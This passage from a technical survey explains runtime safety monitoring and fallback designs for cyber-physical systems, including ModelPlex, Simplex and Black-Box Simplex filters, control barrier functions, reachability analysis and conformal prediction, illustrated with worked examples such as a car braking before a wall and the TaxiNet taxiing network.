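where m is the maximum level. In at most ε seconds, such a flow can add no more than m − x, which is exactly the room left. For example, if a 10-litre tank holds 9.8 litres and the controller runs every half second, the flow may be at most 0.4 litres per second. A theorem prover can show that every run of this model keeps the level between zero and the maximum.

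At run time, the system checks whether the model has at least one run that leads from the last measured state to the current one. The model contains equations of motion, which would be slow to solve on board, so the theorem prover converts the check into ordinary arithmetic in advance. If every step of the real tank matches a possible step of the model, and every run of the model is safe, the real run is safe too.

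One part of the test checks the controller's decisions. If an unverified controller in the example above requests 0.6 litres per second, the monitor can reject the command before any water flows. Another part checks the physical response. Suppose the controller requests 0.1 litres per second, but the level rises by 0.1 litres in half a second instead of 0.05. The tank is not yet full, but a valve may be leaking, and the proof no longer covers what happens next.

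A system can fail the test and still be safe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) proves that a bouncing ball never rises above the height it fell from, using a model in which the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball might land at 5 metres per second and leave the ground at 4, so it fails the test at its first bounce. It is still safe, because it rises less high than the model predicts. The remedy is to prove the requirement for a more general model that allows for lost speed. A model has to be loose enough to include the machine's normal behaviour, or the monitor will keep raising false alarms.

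Sensor noise causes a similar problem, because a measured level almost never exactly matches the predicted one. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state.

When a test fails, a fallback action takes over, such as closing the inlet valve. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback starts early enough only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known bound. Without a known bound, the monitor still detects deviations whenever it takes a measurement, but it may miss deviations between measurements, and the fallback can only reduce the risk.

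### Working out what a neural network must get right

ModelPlex needs a model of the system, and nobody has an accurate model of a camera, the weather and the neural network that interprets the camera's images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid this problem by leaving the camera and network out of the proof. They calculate the conditions that the network's outputs must meet for the rest of the system to stay safe, and then monitor whether the outputs meet them.

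The method was applied to TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network used to guide an aircraft along a taxiway. From a camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller then uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

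A model checker found no way for the controller to break either rule when the estimates were perfect. The researchers then let the estimates take any value and marked every state in which the aircraft breaks a rule. An algorithm worked backwards from those states to find and remove the estimates that lead to them. The result is the weakest assumption, which allows exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe.

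In the simplest version, the aircraft can be left of centre, in the centre or right of centre, and can head left, straight or right. It starts in the centre, heading straight. Suppose the network wrongly places it to the left, so the controller steers right. The aircraft is now right of centre and heading right. If the next estimate makes the controller steer left, the aircraft recovers. Any other command would take it off the taxiway or past the heading limit, so the monitor raises an alarm if the estimate would produce such a command.

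Other errors are harmless. If the aircraft is in the centre but the network places it to the left and heading right, the controller still correctly goes straight on. The researchers also turned the assumption into training and testing requirements that tolerate such errors. Their industry partner uses the requirements to help specify what the network must do.

The monitor uses only the network's estimates, not the aircraft's true position, because the model predicts exactly where each command takes the aircraft from its known starting point. The guarantee therefore still depends on the aircraft moving as the model predicts. A slippery patch or a strong gust could violate that assumption without the network producing an unusual estimate.

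The monitor is small, even though the network is large. In the simplest version, with three positions, the monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 positions, the network has 303 possible estimates, the monitor has 301 states, and the model has 92,709. Generating that monitor took 82 seconds on a laptop.

Alarms are a bigger problem than size. The researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images, and their published error rates show that it classified an aircraft left of centre as centred 68% of the time. A probabilistic model checker confirmed that the monitored aircraft never broke either rule, but the probability of an alarm approached 100% as the taxiing went on. It rose much more slowly with a more accurate network. For comparison, a 1% chance of an alarm at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one alarm over 100 steps.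 In this model every alarm aborts the run, so a monitored aircraft with an inaccurate network stays safe but rarely completes a long run.

The alarm rate also depends on the conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark lighting, so a rate estimated from mixed images may be far too low for a dark taxiway. This monitor never receives the images, so recognising those unlike the training data is a separate task.

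### Judging predicted futures

The monitors described so far check a requirement or an assumption against what has already happened. Many autonomous vehicles also predict several possible trajectories before choosing a command, and a monitor can check these predictions too. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) proposes a temporal logic, SplitLTL, for doing this. Each rule has a condition about the past and a requirement for the future.

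For example, a rule might be that if a car has entered a school zone and not yet left it, its speed must stay below 30 kilometres per hour. One monitor tracks the car's actual history to determine whether the condition holds. If it does, other monitors check each predicted trajectory and discard any in which the car goes too fast. The planner chooses among the rest. If none is left, the car needs another safe response, such as switching to a backup controller.

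The monitor for the past keeps its state between observations, so it doesn't have to reprocess the history. The monitors for the future must restart for every predicted trajectory at every planning cycle. Ulus runs them backwards, from the end of each trajectory to the present. This turns a requirement about the future into one about the past, so the same fast software can handle both.

Even so, checking can take a lot of computation. According to Ulus, a modern system may generate thousands of trajectories, each covering up to 30 seconds and containing hundreds of states. The underlying software takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation. At 100 nanoseconds, checking one rule on 2,000 trajectories of 300 states would take 0.06 seconds, more than half of the 0.1 seconds available to a car that plans ten times a second. Twenty rules would take 1.2 seconds unless the monitors shared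 calculations or ran in parallel. Ulus recommends sharing calculations but gives no timings for SplitLTL itself.

A more basic limit is that the monitor checks predictions, which may be wrong. If the planner fails to predict that a child will step into the road, a trajectory can satisfy every rule and still end in a collision. ModelPlex handles this more cautiously, with a separate monitor that checks the worst effect a command could have when the real system deviates from the model by a bounded amount. This supports a stronger guarantee but rules out more commands.

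### When is the best time to check?

Engineers can sometimes postpone the proof until they know more, instead of monitoring an assumption. In *Self-Verification*, Ring (2021) studied this with an access-control system for a building such as a nuclear power plant. Each user's card opens the doors to certain rooms. In an emergency, the system opens some doors to everyone. Every user must then be able to reach a safe room, but nobody may gain access to a room that is off limits to them.

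These rules can conflict. Suppose two users are in a room with two exits. One exit leads outside through a room that only the first user may enter, and the other through a room that only the second may enter. Opening either exit would let one of the users into a forbidden room, and opening neither would trap them both.

Ring compares three times at which the system could check that no such conflict can arise.

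| Time of the check | Known facts | Cases left to cover | Result of a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| After installation in a building | Layout | All access rights and all positions of users | Operators have to change the layout or restrict access rights |
| After a change to access rights | Layout, access rights | All positions of users | An administrator can correct the access rights |
| When a user asks to enter a room | Layout, access rights, positions | The one new arrangement of users | The door stays shut |

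With ten rooms and five users, there are about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of access rights. Once the rights are fixed, at most 100,000 arrangements of users remain, and when someone asks to enter a room, that falls to one. In theory, fixing a yes-or-no value halves the search, but Ring found that in practice some values make hardly any difference, while others can cut a day-long proof to a few moments.

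Postponing the proof also saved design work. The designers did not have to specify in advance which layouts and access rights are safe. They also did not have to write a program to find escape routes, because the automated prover's output included a suitable set of doors to open.

When checks happen later, people can do less about the errors they find. In Ring's interactive demonstration, checking at the door left users crowding outside rooms they could not enter, and a user could take a long detour only to find the way blocked. Checking after each change to access rights avoided these problems, but adding a card became noticeably slower when there were many cards. Ring considers checking after each change a good compromise, because the search is usually manageable and failures are reported to a trained administrator rather than a user at a door.

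If a late check reveals a design fault, the manufacturer may have to issue an update or recall the product, which is especially costly for hardware. Ring argues that this is still better than never finding the fault. However, the check must not come when the system cannot tolerate a failure. For example, it is too late to discover that there is no escape route once a fire has started. The method also requires a safe state, such as a door staying shut, in which the system can wait if the proof fails. This is a problem for systems such as aircraft, which cannot simply stop in flight.

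## How can a trusted backup keep an unverified controller safe?

The doors in Ring's access-control system can stay shut when a proof fails, but a moving car or aircraft cannot pause. It can still use an unverified controller safely if a trusted backup, such as an emergency brake, takes over in time. Engineers then have to verify only the backup and the rule for switching to it, however complicated the primary controller is. The main problem is finding the last moment at which the backup can still succeed. That moment is easiest to find when the machine moves exactly as its model predicts, because disturbances and delays require extra margins.

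### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car drives straight towards a wall. Its position is x₁, with the wall at 0, so x₁ is −2 when the car is 2 metres away. Its speed is x₂, and its controller chooses an acceleration u between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. The equations of motion are

ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u

The only safety rule is that the car must not pass the wall, so −x₁ ≥ 0. The states that satisfy this rule make up the constraint set, but in some of them a crash is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken the rule but which no controller can stop in time.

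The safe set leaves out these hopeless states. Full braking slows the car by 1 metre per second squared, so the earlier formula for stopping distance, v²/(2b), gives x₂²/2 metres. The car can avoid the wall if this is no more than the distance left:

x₂²/2 ≤ −x₁, which gives h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0

The value of h is twice the gap that an emergency stop would leave between the car and the wall. If the car is standing still or moving away, the condition is −x₁ ≥ 0.

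While the car moves towards the wall, h changes at a rate of −2x₂(1 + u). Under full braking u is −1, so h stays constant, and a car that could stop in time a moment ago still can. The safe set is therefore invariant under the backup controller, which means the car stays in the set as long as the backup is in control. Because of this invariance, checking a single state is enough to guarantee safety for ever.

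Now suppose the car starts at rest, 1.75 metres from the wall, and accelerates as hard as it can. After d metres its speed squared is 2d, so an emergency stop takes another d metres. The car must therefore brake by the halfway point, 0.875 metres from the wall, where its speed is about 1.32 metres per second. The safe set depends on the backup as well as the wall. With brakes half as strong, the car would have to start braking 1.17 metres from the wall.

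### Simplex, one step at a time

The Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi originally proposed for software upgrades, applies this reasoning in every control cycle. A filter uses the model to predict the state that the primary controller's command would produce. The filter passes the command to the actuators if that state is in the safe set, and otherwise sends the backup controller's command.

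The table shows the decisions of a filter that checks the car ten times a second while the primary controller keeps requesting full acceleration.

| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance after another 0.1 s of acceleration (m) | Braking distance needed then (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.145 | 1.1 | 1.030 | 0.720 | Accelerate |
| 1.2 | 1.030 | 1.2 | 0.905 | 0.845 | Accelerate |
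| 1.3 | 0.905 | 1.3 | 0.770 | 0.980 | Brake |
| 1.4 | 0.780 | 1.2 | 0.655 | 0.845 | Brake |

At 1.3 seconds the car could still stop in time, but not after another step of acceleration. The filter therefore has to check the state one step ahead. If it checked only the current state, it would let the car accelerate at 1.3 seconds and detect the problem at 1.4 seconds, too late to stop.

A car that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The filter accepts a command only after checking that it leads to a safe state. Otherwise the car brakes, which keeps it in the safe set because the set is invariant under braking. This argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller behaves, so developers can replace that controller without repeating the proof. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare the arrangement to a driving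 instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student can drive as long as the instructor is able to intervene.

The filter and the backup must also keep running when the primary controller crashes. Neural networks usually run on large software libraries and general-purpose operating systems, which attackers can target and whose response times vary. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) divided a single chip into two isolated virtual machines, one for the neural network and one for the sensors, actuators, monitor and backup. The backup can then take over even if the network's command arrives late or not at all. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a rover. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this pairing of an unverified part with a simpler, verifiable one to perception.

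### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the primary controller stayed off after a failure until a person turned it back on. A filter that returns control automatically may switch back and forth between the two controllers. In the wall example, once the car has slowed to 0.2 metres per second, 8 centimetres from the wall, the filter would allow another step of acceleration and then immediately brake again. Such rapid switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant.

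Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, set a stricter condition for returning control to the neural controller than for taking it away. They tested this approach on a simulated rover that drives at up to 0.8 metres per second and must stay at least 0.2 metres from obstacles. At top speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. That distance is the sum of the required 0.2-metre gap, 0.2 metres for braking and a small allowance for blind spots between sensors. The backup stops the rover, then drives it in a safe direction. The neural controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch to the backup for several steps.

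Neural Simplex also retrains the neural controller while the backup is driving. The neural controller keeps proposing commands, and a simulation calculates where each would have led. Any command the backup could not have recovered from receives a large penalty. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs with the rover and was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which allowed one training update.

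The researchers then tested the neural controller without its backup from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. The 71,000 retraining updates, which concentrated on situations the rover had encountered, helped more than extending the original training by three million samples.

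The safety guarantee does not depend on the retraining, which only reduces the need for the backup. However, the way the safeguard handles mistakes during training affects whether controllers learn to avoid them. In an experiment with an inverted pendulum, one set of controllers was trained with the backup's command replacing every unrecoverable one, both in the simulation and in the training data. Those controllers produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, probably because their training data never included the consequences of their own mistakes. Controllers that were penalized for their own unrecoverable commands produced none in testing.

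A second application is an artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood glucose by delivering insulin but cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. The most the backup can do is switch off the pump, so the filter has to reject any dose that would later take the patient's glucose below 4 millimoles per litre, even if glucose is still normal at the time. Phan and colleagues started with a deliberately undertrained controller, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it no longer did so in any of them.

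### Computing the safe set beforehand or on board

The wall example has a simple formula for the safe set, but most machines do not. One solution is to simulate the backup manoeuvre on board. Engineers first identify a small backup set of states in which the system can remain. For the car, this set contains every state in which the car has not passed the wall and is either standing still or moving away. An aircraft can fly in circles through clear air. A spacecraft near another can coast around it on an ellipse.

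In each cycle, the filter predicts the next state under the primary controller's command and simulates the backup from there. It accepts the command if the simulated trajectory stays in the constraint set and ends in the backup set. For the car at 1.3 seconds, the simulation starts 0.77 metres from the wall at 1.4 metres per second and ends 0.21 metres beyond the wall. The filter therefore brakes, as it would with the formula, but it must simulate 14 steps instead of evaluating one inequality. It also checks the trajectory only at each time step, so engineers need short steps or a margin to rule out a collision between steps.

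The alternative is to compute the safe set before deployment and store it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) does this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The robot's state is its distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path. The researchers first found a small region around the path in which the backup controller always steers the robot closer. They then divided all other states into cells and calculated every trajectory that could start in each cell. A cell counted as safe if all of these trajectories stayed within 1 metre of the path and entered the small region within 3.5 seconds. They divided any cell that failed into smaller cells and tested those.

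Sharp bends make recovery harder, so the researchers computed a separate safe set for each range of curvature. The robot estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the states that are safe for every curvature it may soon meet. On a left-hand bend, for example, it does not need to allow for a sharp right-hand one. This gives the primary controller more freedom than a single set valid for every bend would.

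The computation before deployment took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup controller. On the robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control cycle. This left time to check the stored sets of two backup controllers, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that returns to the path sooner. In simulations at 1.5 metres per second, the filter with only the fast backup intervened when the robot was 0.39 metres off its path on average. With both backups, it did not have to intervene until the robot was 0.44 metres off on average.

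Engineers can also divide the work between the two stages. Hobbs and colleagues point out that computing a larger backup set in advance shortens the simulation needed on board. A stored set suits a small processor and surroundings that designers can describe in advance. Simulation is better when the surroundings change, because the filter can add a new obstacle without recomputing the whole set. It also works better for complex machines, for which computing a large safe set may be impossible.

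A filter's safety guarantee depends on which controller it simulates. Musau and colleagues tested a one-tenth-scale racing car that calculates all the positions it could reach under the primary controller's command. The backup takes over if any of these overlaps with an obstacle or with the predicted position of another car. If none does, the result shows that the car is safe for the period the calculation covers. If that period is shorter than the backup needs to stop or swerve, the result does not show that the backup could still prevent a collision afterwards. The calculation also assumes that the other cars keep their speed and direction.

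Designers also choose when the simulated backup should begin. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in a simulated hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup drove the robot into a pocket in the side wall. One method, model predictive shielding, checked whether the robot could follow its primary controller for 0.1 seconds and then still retreat. With this method, the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached its goal.

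A method called gatekeeper also considered later switching times, up to ten seconds ahead. The robot waited in the pocket until the obstacle had passed, and gatekeeper then found a safe trajectory to the goal, where the robot could remain. The primary controller controlled the robot 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% under model predictive shielding. To consider later switches, gatekeeper has to simulate everything the primary controller will do until the switch, along with the obstacle's movement, whereas the original Simplex filter needs only the primary controller's next command.

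### Changing the command instead of replacing it

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it completely. A control barrier filter makes the smallest change that safety requires, but it starts earlier. It limits how quickly the car may use up its remaining room:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. When there is plenty of room, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it must not fall. If α(h) = h, for example, h can never be less than h(0)e^(−t), which is always positive if the car starts with room to spare.

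For the car, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. It chooses the acceleration u between −1 and 1 that minimises

(u − u_des)², subject to −2x₂(1 + u) + α(h) ≥ 0

where u_des is the acceleration the primary controller requests. This type of problem is called a quadratic program, and a computer can usually solve one quickly.

Suppose the car is 2 metres from the wall, travelling at 1 metre per second, and the primary controller commands an acceleration of 1. Then h is 3, and with α(h) = h the condition becomes −2(1 + u) + 3 ≥ 0, or u ≤ 0.5, so the filter cuts the acceleration to 0.5. Simplex would not yet intervene, because after another 0.1 seconds of full acceleration the car would have 1.90 metres left and need 0.61 metres to stop.

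The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. On the drive that starts 1.75 metres from the wall, the filter begins to reduce the acceleration at 1.53 metres. With α(h) = 5h, it would not act until 1.10 metres, but the car would then have to slow down more abruptly.

The optimisation problem for the car always has a solution inside the safe set, because full braking makes the first term of the condition zero and α(h) is never negative there. For more complicated machines, the hard part is finding a function h that guarantees a solution. Even for the car, the distance to the wall would not work as h. A command u changes the speed immediately but the distance only later, so u would not appear in the condition and the filter could not enforce it.

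If no formula for h is available, a barrier filter can calculate the remaining room by simulating a backup manoeuvre. In Kim and colleagues' hallway test, this version left the primary controller's command unchanged only 28.8% of the time, and the robot did not reach its goal.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, only one of the four basic designs, a barrier filter with a formula for h, can work without a backup controller. They still recommend having a backup in case the optimisation finds no solution, which Jäger and colleagues warn can happen when several constraints conflict or the actuators are too weak. Hobbs and colleagues favour barrier filters because they intervene gradually, but Jäger and colleagues point out that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Gradual intervention is an advantage when the measured state is exact, but noisy measurements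 may remove that advantage.

Barrier filters are particularly useful when the primary controller changes often. The Robotarium, for example, is a laboratory where people anywhere can upload programs to control a group of small robots. Checking every program in advance would be impractical, so a barrier filter adjusts the robots' commands to prevent collisions. The robots move simply enough for engineers to compute the safe set beforehand.

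### A backup that nobody has verified

If a filter simulates the backup manoeuvre before accepting each command, it does not need a proof that the backup controller always works. Only that particular manoeuvre has to pass the check. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a design where both controllers can be unverified.

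In each cycle, the primary controller proposes one command. The backup controller adds a sequence of commands to follow it, which should bring the system to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely. A decision module simulates this whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or if the controllers or the check take too long, the module carries out the next command from the stored plan.

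For the car, a plan might be to accelerate for 0.1 seconds, brake to a stop and stay there. At 1.3 seconds the new plan would take the car past the wall, so the module rejects it. The car keeps following the plan the module accepted at 1.2 seconds, which has now reached its braking step, and stops in time even if the backup controller has crashed.

The system provably always has a safe plan to follow. It begins with one, following part of a safe plan leaves a shorter safe plan, and the decision module replaces a plan only with another that it has found to be safe. A poor backup controller cannot cause an accident, but it may lead the decision module to take control from the primary controller more often. To guarantee that the primary controller always stays in charge, its commands must always leave a way to recover, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the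 decision module must accept every safe plan.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots that started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers relied on an optimisation that does not always find the best answer. At step 11 of a test with seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the previous plan kept the robots apart. With 12 robots, the module fell back on a stored plan ten times. All 12 reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

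The second study used a detailed simulation of F-16 aircraft, each with 16 state variables. The aircraft started at points around a circle and flew towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The backup controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks are an imperfect compression of a table of hundreds of gigabytes, and the original system was designed for two aircraft. The first safe plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles.

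| Number of aircraft | Smallest separation with the networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex (1,500 feet required) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let the aircraft come far closer than the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on much longer detours than Black-Box Simplex did. The 15 aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

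These results show that two faulty controllers can form a safe system, at least when the decision module's model is accurate. They are less conclusive about whether the module can finish its computation in time. It had to decide every two seconds, and the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft on a laptop. At that speed, simulating 15 aircraft one after another would cover only about seven seconds of flight between decisions. Without a faster or parallel simulation, the check of a longer plan would finish late, and the aircraft would follow their stored plan instead of their primary controllers.

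### What the guarantees presuppose

Moving work from design time to run time changes what has to be right for the guarantee to hold.

| Design | Work before deployment | Work in each cycle | Assumptions behind the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex with a stored safe set | Compute the set and prove that it is invariant under the backup | Predict one step and look up the result | The set is valid for the conditions the system meets |
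| Simplex with a simulated backup | Find a backup set and prove that the backup can remain in it | Simulate the backup manoeuvre | The simulation includes every relevant obstacle and finishes in time |
| Control barrier filter | Find h and α for which an allowed command always exists | Solve an optimisation problem | The solver finds an answer in time, and cycles are short enough for the condition to hold between them |
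| Black-Box Simplex | Verify the decision module and supply a first safe plan | Generate a plan and simulate all of it | The module never accepts an unsafe plan, and the system really can remain in the final state |

The last assumption in the table can be hard to justify. In the F-16 study, a plan counted as permanently safe if it ended with all the aircraft nearly level and moving apart for several seconds. Two aircraft that are moving apart will continue to do so if they fly straight at constant speed, so the plan is safe only if the aircraft fly that way afterwards and no other traffic is in the way.

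All four designs also need the system to start in a safe state, since no filter can keep a car from hitting the wall if it is already too close. They protect only against hazards in the constraint set, so a car that brakes in time for the wall may still be hit from behind if the constraints don't cover following traffic.

The most demanding assumption is that the model is exact. Jäger and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations in which the robot moved according to the same equations as in the proof and its steering failed for three seconds. Checking one step ahead kept it within 1 metre of its path every time. On the physical robot, the same check let it stray up to 11 metres.

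## How does a safety guarantee hold when the model, the sensors and the learned parts are uncertain?

A safety filter that relies on an exact model can act too late on a real machine, as it did on the delivery robot that strayed up to 11 metres from its path. Engineers can instead assume each error stays within a known bound, and prove the system is safe for every error within that bound. If they have no reliable bound, they can use past data to estimate how often errors will exceed a given limit. Neural networks are the hardest case, because nobody knows in advance exactly which inputs they will get wrong.

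### Allowing for the worst case

The car in the previous section drives towards a wall and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v, so at 8 metres from the wall its highest safe speed is 4 metres per second.

Now suppose the brakes may have lost up to 20% of their force. The car's deceleration could then be as low as 0.8 metres per second squared, which raises its worst-case stopping distance to v²/1.6. Its position estimate may also be wrong by up to 0.5 metres, and the car may continue at constant speed for up to 0.5 seconds before the brakes respond.

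| Uncertainty allowed for | Condition at a measured distance of 8 metres | Highest safe speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | v²/2 ≤ 8 | 4.00 |
| Loss of up to 20% of braking | v²/1.6 ≤ 8 | 3.58 |
| The same, and a position error of up to 0.5 m | v²/1.6 ≤ 7.5 | 3.46 |
| The same, and a delay of up to 0.5 s | 0.5v + v²/1.6 ≤ 7.5 | 3.09 |

With all three allowances, the car has to approach the wall 23% more slowly. When the brakes work perfectly and the position is known exactly, it could stop from 3.09 metres per second with more than 3 metres to spare. That room goes unused because the guarantee also has to cover the worst case.

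The states from which a controller can keep the system safe despite every allowed disturbance make up the robust safe set. For machines more complicated than this car, engineers can compute it with a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game. The controller chooses a command u to keep the system as far from danger as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance d that brings it as close as possible. If m(x) is the margin in state x, such as the distance to the wall, and f(x, u, d) is the next state, the value of the game satisfies

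V(x) = min { m(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur if the controller and the disturbance both play perfectly. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses this value to define the largest possible robust safe set. A negative value means that the worst disturbance makes failure unavoidable. For example, a car 8 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it has lost 20% of its braking, so its value is −2 before it has hit anything.

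The result is cautious because the opponent chooses after the controller. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that this gives the opponent an information advantage, since it can react instantly to the controller's command. Real wind doesn't respond to steering commands, so a system outside the robust safe set may well stay safe, though the guarantee covers only systems inside the set.

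### Computing the possible futures on board

The computation needed to find a robust safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in other kinds of reachability analysis. Engineers have therefore usually computed these sets before deployment, but a stored set may be wrong if the surroundings have since changed. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a stale set as a stale safety guarantee and presents software that recomputes the set on a graphics processor while the robot is running. This makes frequent updates practical for models with few variables, but the computation still grows exponentially as variables are added.

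Another approach is to do the slow computation before the flight, so that only a lookup is needed during it. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for drones controlled by neural networks. It uses reachability analysis to calculate every position the drone could reach in a given time. A single simulated path can't prove that the drone is safe, because the wind may push it off that path.

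The drone's change in position depends on its speed, its acceleration and the wind, but not on where it starts. Engineers can therefore divide speeds and accelerations into small ranges, calculate the possible changes in position for each range, and store them in a table. In flight, the monitor looks up the changes for the drone's current speed and acceleration and adds them to its current position. If any resulting position breaks a safety rule, for example by lying beyond a boundary the drone must not cross, the monitor can raise an alarm or switch to a backup controller.

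These predictions typically extend 5 to 20 seconds ahead. Beyond that, the range of possible positions becomes too large to be useful, as in the earlier example of the car near a pedestrian crossing. Baheri and colleagues also leave out other aircraft that can't be controlled or predicted. The monitor has no bound on their movements, so it cannot calculate where they might be.

### When the bound itself is wrong

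A proof that covers every disturbance within a bound guarantees nothing outside it. Suppose the car approaches the wall at 3.09 metres per second, the speed that allows for a 20% loss of braking, but the brakes have lost 40%. If the measured position is exact and the brakes respond immediately, the car needs 7.94 metres and stops 6 centimetres from the wall. If they respond half a second late, it hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second. The allowances for other errors may cover a mistake in one bound, but nobody can rely on this.

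The right bound may also vary from place to place. A drone may meet light wind over an open field and strong gusts beside a tall building, so a single bound for the whole flight would be needlessly strict over the field or too weak beside the building. One remedy is to train a neural network to approximate the safe set for a range of bounds, so that the drone can switch between them. However, the original version of this method assumes that the bound stays constant once chosen. *From Space to Time* (2025) extends the method to wind that varies from place to place by treating a change in space as a change over time along the drone's route.

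The system can also learn the bound from data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* applies the game to a learned world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. The opponent may alter these predictions, but only within a set calibrated to errors the model has actually made.

One limit of learning during operation is that an update may come too late to help. If the car detects the 40% loss when it is 8 metres from the wall, its highest safe speed is 2.71 metres per second, so at 3.09 it is already outside the new robust safe set. To avoid this, it would have to test its brakes earlier, while it still had room to stop.

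The other limit is that future errors can exceed the largest error so far. If the car has measured its braking on 99 similar occasions, the probability that the next measurement will be worse than all of them is one in 100. A bound learned from data therefore holds only with some probability, and conformal prediction is a way to make that probability precise.

### What 99 past errors can guarantee

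Suppose a car predicts where each pedestrian will be in two seconds. Its engineers have measured the errors of 99 past predictions, and the 90th smallest is 0.6 metres. If the next case is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked together, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than 0.6 metres.

With K past errors and a permitted miss rate of δ, engineers take the error whose rank is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This requires only that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. Engineers don't need to know how the predictor works or what pattern its errors follow.

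The guarantee combines easily with the safety margins described earlier. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) calculates the worst margin over all trajectories within the error limit and overrides the primary controller if this margin is negative. For example, if a robot must stay 2 metres from people and predicts a distance of 3 metres, its predicted margin is 1 metre. An error limit of 0.6 metres leaves a margin of at least 0.4 metres, so the robot may continue. A limit of 1.2 metres would make the worst margin −0.2 metres and trigger the override.

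Conformal prediction, like failure-free testing, needs very large amounts of data to guarantee that failures are very rare. If engineers have 99 measured errors and use the largest as the limit, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 1%. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 1,000 takes 999 errors, and one in a billion takes almost a billion.

The 90% is also an average. If 80% of trips take place by day, with 98% coverage, and the rest at night, with 58%, the overall coverage is still 90%. A pedestrian who crosses the road at night then gets much less protection than 90% coverage would give. The true coverage also depends on which past cases happened to be chosen. For a particular set of 99 errors, it typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

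### The cost of looking further ahead

A car's predictions must be right for a whole manoeuvre. If it makes ten predictions, each with 90% coverage, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten stay within their limits is only 35%. Errors in consecutive predictions usually occur together, so the true figure may be higher, but engineers cannot assume this.

One solution is to divide the permitted miss rate among the predictions. For all ten to stay within their limits with 90% probability, each may miss only 1% of the time, so the limit rises from the 90th smallest of the 99 errors to the largest. With 30 predictions, each may miss only a third of 1% of the time, and 99 past cases are too few.

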